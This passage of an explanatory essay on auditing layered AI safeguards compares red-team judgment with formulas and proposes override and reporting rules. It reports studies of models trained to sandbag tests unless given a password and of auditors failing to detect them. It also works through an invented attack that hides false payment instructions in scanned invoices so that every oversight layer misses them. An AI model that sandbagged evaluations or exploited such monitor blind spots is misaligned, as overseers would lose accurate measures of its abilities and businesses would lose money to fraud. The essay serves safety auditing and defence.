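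Access probably made much of the difference, especially since the training data openly discussed the supposed errors. But only one team had restricted access, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level.

Every team in that experiment examined a model that had a hidden objective, so none could raise a false alarm about a benign one. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained two models to sandbag, which means to conceal an ability during a test. These models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers also prepared three benign models, some with odd but harmless habits such as overusing double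 negatives.

A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three benign models as sandbaggers. Calling every model benign would have classified three correctly. The auditors then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

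| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | Weights and training data | All three found it |
| Hidden objective, one team | Ordinary interface | Did not find it |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Prompts, transcripts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models correct |

The false alarms matter as much as the miss. The auditors treated double negatives and other strange habits as evidence of deception. A probe of one sandbagging model's internal activity correctly indicated deception, but probes also raised false alarms about benign models, so the auditors could not tell which results to trust.

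Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training also improved some benign models, so improvement is an imperfect sign of sandbagging. A developer could still use the training to remove this kind of sandbagging without knowing which models do it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained with a password may be easier to fix than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own.

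The auditors faced opponents who had deliberately built models to fool them, and such models may be harder to detect than problems that arose by accident. In an easier practice game the auditors mostly succeeded, though they still missed one sandbagging model. The study included only ten models and one team of auditors, so it can't establish a general success rate. But it is a strong reason not to treat a red team's suspicion, or lack of it, as a measurement.

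### When formulas beat experts

The strongest evidence against relying on expert judgment comes from psychology and medicine. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The studies covered health and human behaviour, including diagnoses and treatment outcomes. The fixed procedure did clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in 8. On average, the fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate.

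More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when their information included a clinical interview. This counts against the view that auditors should rely on the "soft signals" that Dutch hospital boards valued. A conversation can reveal something important, but people may give what they learn too much weight.

Most of these formulas had succeeded on cases with known outcomes, whereas nobody has checked the Delegation Risk Framework's score against real failures. This difference only partly weakens the comparison, because the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas that add up relevant factors with equal weights can outperform experts. They succeed partly because they treat identical cases identically, which people often don't.

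Even a crude formula has to include factors that predict the outcome. Yang found that changing vendors did little to reduce shared misses, so an independence score that mostly counts vendors would be consistent but not accurate. Grove and colleagues' findings therefore support using a joint miss rate from a good test over a red team's guess at that rate, but they give little support to a score from a look-up table.

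The studies also compared ways of combining information to make a prediction. They did not test who was better at discovering that essential information was missing. No formula in the audit guide would have led Microsoft's team to the outdated video program. Once the team had shown that its attack worked, the finding didn't depend on anyone's ability to predict. But if the team had estimated how many customers an attacker would harm, that estimate would still have been a guess.

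### Which judgments red teams can learn from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuition only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and they can learn those cues through practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

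Nurses who care for newborns often meet both conditions. Some could recognise an infection before blood tests confirmed it, and they soon learned from the tests whether they were right. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein also noted that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Financial auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at judging signs of fraud.

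Red teams have a similar mixture of skills. Someone who writes an attack can usually see within minutes whether it gets past the safeguards, then change it and try again. After thousands of attempts, a tester's hunches about where to look next are worth taking seriously. The cues behind those hunches can change when a developer replaces a model, so testers have to keep practising on current systems.

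Red-team reviewers get almost no feedback on how often a weakness would lead to catastrophe. Suppose they call five systems low-risk when each actually has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 77% chance that none of the five will, which would make the reviewers appear to have been right every time. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be 95%, so a clean record barely helps distinguish the two risk levels. METR's judgment that Anthropic's risk was low is hard to check for this reason. Its criticism that particular evidence doesn't support a particular claim is easier to check, at least for a reader who can see the evidence.

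Developers could create some of the missing feedback by planting known weaknesses in some copies of their systems, leaving other copies unmodified, and recording what the red team catches and what it wrongly reports. The sandbagging study did this for models. For whole architectures, developers might plant a shared prompt template or a review queue that nobody reads. This would measure the red team's skill at finding weaknesses like the planted ones, which may not resemble those that arise naturally. It would not measure how often catastrophe follows.

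### Blind spots that red teams share

A second red team adds less than it seems to if it thinks like the first. Barrett and colleagues tried to prevent this within their own group by having members assess the evidence alone before discussing it. This keeps members from swaying one another, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

Many red teams use AI to write attacks or search logs, and if Ghanem's hypothesis is right, a model related to the ones under test may share their blind spots. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, and Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic's risk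 report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well have found real faults in it, but it can't count as an independent reviewer without evidence that it notices what Anthropic's staff and models miss.

Overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many weaknesses remain, but only if the teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in the safeguards and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Since the second team found half of the first team's 20, its 15 should be about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so an estimated 5 are still undiscovered.

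Now suppose that both teams generate their attacks with the same model, and that another 30 weaknesses exist which this model would never lead them to. The two lists and the estimate of 30 would be the same, but the true total would be 60, with 35 undiscovered. To find some of those 35, a developer could give one team a different way of searching, such as having people who know the service work without the attack model. Yang's results suggest that this would help more than switching to another vendor's model, though Yang compared safeguards rather than red teams.

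## When judgment should override the estimate

Suppose an audit produces a low joint miss rate and the red team still objects to the release. A manager who sides with the red team makes an override, a recorded decision to act on expert judgment against what the score recommends. Red teams can be wrong, so the response should depend on what the objector can show:

| What the objector has | Example | What it justifies |
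|---|---|---|
| A reproducible finding | One kind of request keeps getting past every layer, and a colleague can repeat the result | Revising the number |
| A reasoned objection to the audit's assumptions | The auditor tested an older version of the judge model | Withholding the number until someone retests |
| An unexplained worry | An experienced tester thinks the logs look too clean but can't say why | Pausing for a fixed time to investigate |

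A reproducible finding can change the estimate because testers can count how often it occurs. A single joint miss usually isn't enough. If the estimated joint miss rate is 1.3%, about 13 in every 1,000 harmful requests should get past every layer, so a red team that finds one of them has learned nothing new about the rate. The finding matters if similar requests keep getting through, or if the developer had claimed that none would.

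A reasoned objection to an estimate often doesn't show how large the error is. If the judge model has changed since the audit, the true rate could now be higher or lower. A guess of 3% would be no better supported than the original 1.3%, so the auditor should report that there is no current estimate.

An unexplained worry supports even less, but a short pause may still be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the worry is justified, d the chance that an investigation would find the problem, H the harm this would prevent and C the cost of the pause. The pause is worth its cost if

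p × d × H > C

If one such worry in 20 is justified, and investigators would find half of the real problems, the harm has to be more than 40 times the loss from the delay to justify a pause. These inputs are guesses, but they help explain why a two-day pause is much easier to justify than a six-month one. The pause should have a deadline and a list of things to test.

### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, an early advocate of prediction by formula, described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. If it predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should expect the professor to stay at home.

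The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to include. Few objections are this clear. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

Five conditions favour overriding an independence score, and some are closer to a broken leg than others:

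- **A missing dependency.** The auditor treated a judge model and a human reviewer as separate, but both read the same summary. Anyone can confirm this from the system's configuration, and it is clear how it could make both fail.
- **A demonstrated joint failure.** The red team can repeatedly get one kind of request past every layer. The failure is certain, but its effect on the overall rate depends on how common such requests are.
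- **A changed system.** The developer or a vendor has replaced a model, as happened during Yang's tests. The change is easy to verify, but its effect is unknown.
- **Use unlike the test.** The auditor tested single requests, but customers now leave the agent working for hours. Someone has to judge whether the difference matters.
- **An adversary who can choose cases.** The joint miss rate may be accurate for ordinary requests, but an attacker can keep using whichever kind works.

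### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to process invoices, and a judge model, a set of rules and a human reviewer can each block a payment. An auditor runs 1,000 fraudulent requests through the system, and 13 get past all three layers, so the joint miss rate is 1.3%.

The red team then hides false payment instructions in scanned attachments. All three layers fail in 8 of 10 attempts, because each of them reads the agent's summary of the invoice and the summary leaves out the scan. The company expects about 2% of fraudulent requests to use such scans. If the auditor's figure holds for the other 98%, the joint miss rate is

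0.98 × 1.3% + 0.02 × 80% = 1.27% + 1.6% ≈ 2.9%

This is more than twice the auditor's figure. The calculation assumes that the auditor's test cases included no such scans, and they can't have included many. If 20 of the 1,000 cases had been such scans, they alone would have produced about 16 joint misses, but the auditor counted only 13 in total.

Someone who knows about the scans and can choose to use them succeeds about 80% of the time. If attempts are independent, that person has a 96% chance of getting at least one of two payments through. The company could use the 2.9% to estimate its losses from the expected mix of fraud, but it should use the 80% when deciding whether a determined thief could get past its safeguards.

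With 8 successes in 10 trials, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. If the other figures are right, this puts the overall joint miss rate between 2.2% and 3.2%, so even ten trials are enough to conclude that 1.3% is too low for this use.

The 2% share is a bigger source of uncertainty. The joint miss rate would be about 1.7% if 0.5% of fraudulent requests used such scans, and about 5.2% if 5% did. The share would probably rise once thieves learned that the method works. The company might therefore learn more from checking how often such scans appear in real fraud attempts than from running another 90 trials.

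The 80% figure could also be too high because red teams report the attacks that worked best. Suppose the team had tried 20 kinds of attack ten times each, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. About one of the 20 would still succeed at least eight times by luck. Repeating the chosen attack on new invoices would correct for this. If 80 of 100 new attempts succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%. The invoices should differ from one another, since the attack could succeed on ten versions of one invoice because of the same quirk.

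Suppose the company then lets the judge model read the scans, and the next ten attacks all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level. The red team would need about 229 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1.3%, so ten trials are far too few to restore confidence in the system, even though they can be enough to lower it.

### What happened when people overruled a score

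Two large studies compared people's decisions to override a score with the score's recommendations. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they wanted. The test was informative, since workers stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced it.

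Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while passing over someone with a higher one. The 445 managers in the study, who made about 91,000 hires, made an average of 22% of the exceptions they could have. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 6% to 7% shorter employment. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would have kept its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

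The managers might have known something that the test missed. To check, the study compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager first passed over and later hired. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers were trading length of service for higher productivity.

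The study had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. But the pattern still held in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled or complex work, which would include designing attacks on AI safeguards.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

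A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because they release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

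The successful judges were less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but they had about as much experience, so seniority is a poor guide to who should have the power to override. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less successful judges also overreacted by detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A red team could make the same mistake after a widely reported AI incident.

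Both studies are a reason to avoid frequent exceptions to a score that works, but nobody has shown that an independence score from a look-up table works.

### Should judgment count in only one direction?

Under an asymmetric rule, experts could freely lower confidence in a system but would need new evidence to raise it. For example, a tester could delay a release over a worry they couldn't explain, but a manager could not approve a system with a poor score just because it seemed safe.

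The worked example gives one reason for this rule. Eight successful attacks out of ten seriously undermined the auditor's estimate, but ten failed attacks would have done little to support it, and an opinion without any trials would have done even less. Wrongly approving a dangerous system can also do much more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one.

Experts may also face pressure to approve, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch, and a favourable score can make it easier to give in. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if an algorithm had recommended the decision. A manager who approves an AI system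 with a low entanglement tax is similarly protected from blame.

Public pressure can also have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely, just before a re-election vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. In both studies, people under pressure may have chosen the easiest decision to defend.

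The main objection to an asymmetric rule is that it would cause many false alarms. Suppose 2 of 100 planned releases are dangerous, and a red team objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. It would raise about 21 objections, and about 2 would be right. If each objection delayed a release by a week, the company would accept about 21 weeks of delay to catch about 2 dangerous releases. This could be worthwhile, but after so many false alarms, managers might start ignoring the red team. Delay can also be dangerous if the new version fixes a weakness in the one already in use.

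Teams could also use an unrestricted veto for office politics, by blocking a rival's product or demanding more staff in return for dropping a vague objection. If objections could only lower confidence, old complaints would pile up, and a system could become impossible to approve even if no one had found a fault in it.

The bail study also gives no reason to think cautious overrides are more accurate than lenient ones. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, so judges overruled it towards detention slightly more often than towards release. Some of the cautious overrides were reactions to unrelated crimes. The case for asymmetry therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does and on people's incentives. It is weaker for bail, where a false alarm puts someone in jail, than for an AI release that can wait a few days.

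These are reasons to let any tester stop a release for a few days, but to require a reproducible finding or a specific objection to the audit before extending the pause. If nobody produced either by the deadline, the release could go ahead with the worry on record. Managers would still need new evidence to improve a score. Testers who expect to lose a bonus or a promotion for requesting a pause will probably keep quiet, so someone outside the release team should handle the requests.

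### How nuclear regulators combine calculation and judgment

The US nuclear regulator has a formal method for using a calculated risk without letting it settle the decision. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes to a plant's licensed design or operation. It has five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the plant has requested an exemption.
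2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The plant monitors the effects.

The NRC uses the calculated risk mainly to check the fourth principle. If a change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by less than 1 in a million, the NRC will consider it even without a figure for the plant's total risk. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. It treats these boundaries as approximate and examines a proposal more closely as its calculated risk approaches one of them.

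A low risk estimate cannot make up for a failure on another principle, because "none of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself". Defence in depth exists partly to protect against unforeseen failures, which the calculation leaves out. Safety margins allow for errors in the analysis and data. The NRC calls the risk from missing items "completeness uncertainty" and accepts that its size may be impossible to estimate. One example it gives is how an organisation's performance affects safety.

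Common-cause failures, a form of entanglement, get a separate review. Even if the risk model includes some of them, the plant must also judge whether the change could

- introduce a new cause of simultaneous failures
- make an existing cause more likely
- link components in a new way
- weaken an existing defence

An AI developer could ask the same questions whenever it replaces a judge model or gives two layers a shared summary. The answers would reveal a new dependency even if nobody had enough test cases to measure its effect.

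The guide sometimes allows judgment to excuse a high estimate. A plant whose calculated increase is too high may argue that the change has benefits the calculation left out, and the NRC may accept the argument. But even where a plant is allowed to approve its own changes, it must ask the NRC if its numbers exceed the limits. An AI company could adopt the same division by letting an outside reviewer, but not its own managers, excuse a poor score.

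Combining numbers with judgment does not guarantee a good decision. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998, so officials had an earlier version available when they let Davis-Besse keep running. Written criteria for judgment can also become another checklist. When the NRC consulted on the current version, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, worried that the guide's list of factors for assessing defence in depth "may be overly prescriptive".

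### Reports that make overconfidence harder

An audit report can prevent some false assurance by placing the limits of the evidence next to the result. No study has tested the following rules together on AI audits, but each deals with a specific way in which readers could become too confident. For the invented company, the summary might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Joint misses, ordinary fraud | 13 of 1,000 cases: 1.3% (0.7% to 2.2%) |
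| Joint misses, scanned attachments | 8 of 10 cases: 80% (44% to 97%) |
| Do the judge and the rules fail independently? | Not established |
| Control pair | The audit detected a dependence that the auditor had planted |
| Valid for | The listed versions of the models, prompts and rules |
| Dissent | One tester expects audio attachments to cause the same failure; nobody has tested this |

Giving a range instead of a single figure shows how much sampling chance could have affected the result, but it does not account for kinds of cases the auditor left out. The range for ordinary fraud has an upper limit of 2.2%, below the 2.9% the company should expect once it includes scanned attachments. The auditor should therefore state in the report which cases each range covers.

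"Not established" is the right verdict when the auditor finds no dependence but has too little data to rule it out, as in Yang's tests. Readers may still take it to mean that the layers are probably independent, so the report should include a joint miss rate to plan with. If the auditor has run the layers on the same cases, this can be the top of the estimated range. Otherwise it can be the lowest miss rate of any single layer, since the joint rate can't be higher than that on the same cases. For a judge that misses 10% of cases and a rule set that misses 15%, the company would plan for 10% and assume that the rule set catches none of the judge's misses until someone had tested both together. This understates the protection from layers that really are independent, but it gives the developer a reason to pay for the test.

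### Withholding results that fail their own checks

Even a report with these entries can mislead if the software behind the audit contains a mistake. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes five kinds of mistake that the researchers encountered while auditing safety benchmarks:

- A change that should have altered a test prompt left it the same.
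- A text-matching rule extracted the wrong answer from a model's reply.
- The scoring method differed from the one the benchmark was designed for.
- The uncertainty calculation did not keep matching results together.
- The chosen measure did not suit the type of benchmark.

Someone who sees only the final numbers can't detect any of the five. The paper proposes a six-point check that auditors must pass before they treat a result as confirmed. They have to validate and disclose how they scored the answers, how they estimated uncertainty, what type of benchmark they used, and whether repairs to the software had introduced new errors. The researchers applied the check to five benchmarks and two openly available models, and none of the ten combinations produced a confirmed result.

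Similar mistakes could make dependent layers look independent. In the framing test, a bug might remove the agent's framing before it reached the verifier. No decisions would change, and the verifier would appear immune to influence. Or suppose two layers each miss 10% of cases and always fail together, but the auditor's software pairs each verdict from one layer with the other layer's verdict on an unrelated case. The measured joint miss rate would fall from 10% to about 1%, the rate expected if the layers were independent.

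All ten combinations failed, so the study shows that the check is strict but not that it distinguishes sound results from unsound ones. A developer could also abuse withholding by calling an embarrassing result unconfirmed and keeping it private. The report should therefore list each withheld result, with the raw counts and the check it failed.

An auditor can catch some of these errors by adding a control pair, two layers known to be dependent, and checking whether the audit detects the dependence. The simplest control pairs a layer with a copy of its own verdicts. If that layer misses 10% of cases, the pair's entanglement tax should be 10, and a result near 1 would expose the mismatched verdicts.

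An exact copy is easy to detect, so the auditor should also include a weaker dependence. Suppose an artificial second layer copies the first layer's verdict on a random 20% of cases and otherwise misses 10% at random. The joint miss rate is then

10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 10%) = 2.8%

In 1,000 harmful cases, the auditor should find about 28 joint misses instead of the 10 expected under independence. If the audit can't detect that excess, a clean result for the real layers is weak evidence against dependence of that size. The opposite control is a layer that misses cases entirely at random. Its tax with any other layer should be close to 1.

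Ghanem proposes a related test for a model that builds software and one that checks it. Evaluators compare how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. If it misses the builder's flaws twice as often, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to spot as the builder's, or the ratio could reflect a difference in difficulty instead.

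### Expiry dates and dissent

The report's result should expire when a model, a prompt, a rule set or the flow of information between layers changes. A fixed expiry date alone would not be enough, because a vendor can replace a model the day after an audit. But if every small edit cancelled the whole result, developers might delay safety fixes to keep it valid.

Partial expiry would reduce this problem. If the auditor has kept the test cases and each layer's verdicts, the developer can rerun only the changed layer and any layer that reads its output, then recount the joint misses. This works for small updates, but an agent with new tools may be able to do harm in ways that none of the old cases cover.

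Dissent should appear beside the score so that people who read only the summary will see it. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections did not reach the senior managers responsible for the launch. The dissenter should write the entry and name a test that could settle the disagreement. In the invented report, this would be a trial with audio attachments. Some testers may need to remain anonymous, and a company should expect a few entries written mainly to avoid later blame.

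### Finding out whether overrides were right

A company that allows overrides should keep a log to test whether overrides improve decisions. Each entry would record the system's version, the decision the score supported, what people decided and why. It should also include a prediction that someone can check, such as "at least three of the next twenty audio attacks will get past every layer". People must write the entry before they know the outcome, or they may remember their reasons as better than they were.

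The outcomes of blocked releases are the hardest to observe. If a company stops a release and no harm follows, the system may have been dangerous or safe. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem, because nobody could see what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low enough risk score, so the outcomes under those judges helped the researchers estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar defendants.

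An AI developer has too few releases for that method, but it can keep testing a blocked system in isolation and investigate a random sample of releases to which nobody objected. Suppose investigators find serious weaknesses in 15 of 50 systems that the red team worried about, and in 14 of 50 others examined just as carefully. The red team's worries would then have been almost useless for identifying the weaker systems, even though the investigations were well worth doing.

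Companies can rarely tell from the log which individuals have good judgment. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the bail study's estimates were too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably. If 7 of a tester's 10 overrides are right, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Companies would learn more by grouping overrides by the reason given and sharing the results with one another. They might find, for example, that objections about missing dependencies are usually right while unexplained worries rarely are, and adjust the length of a pause accordingly.
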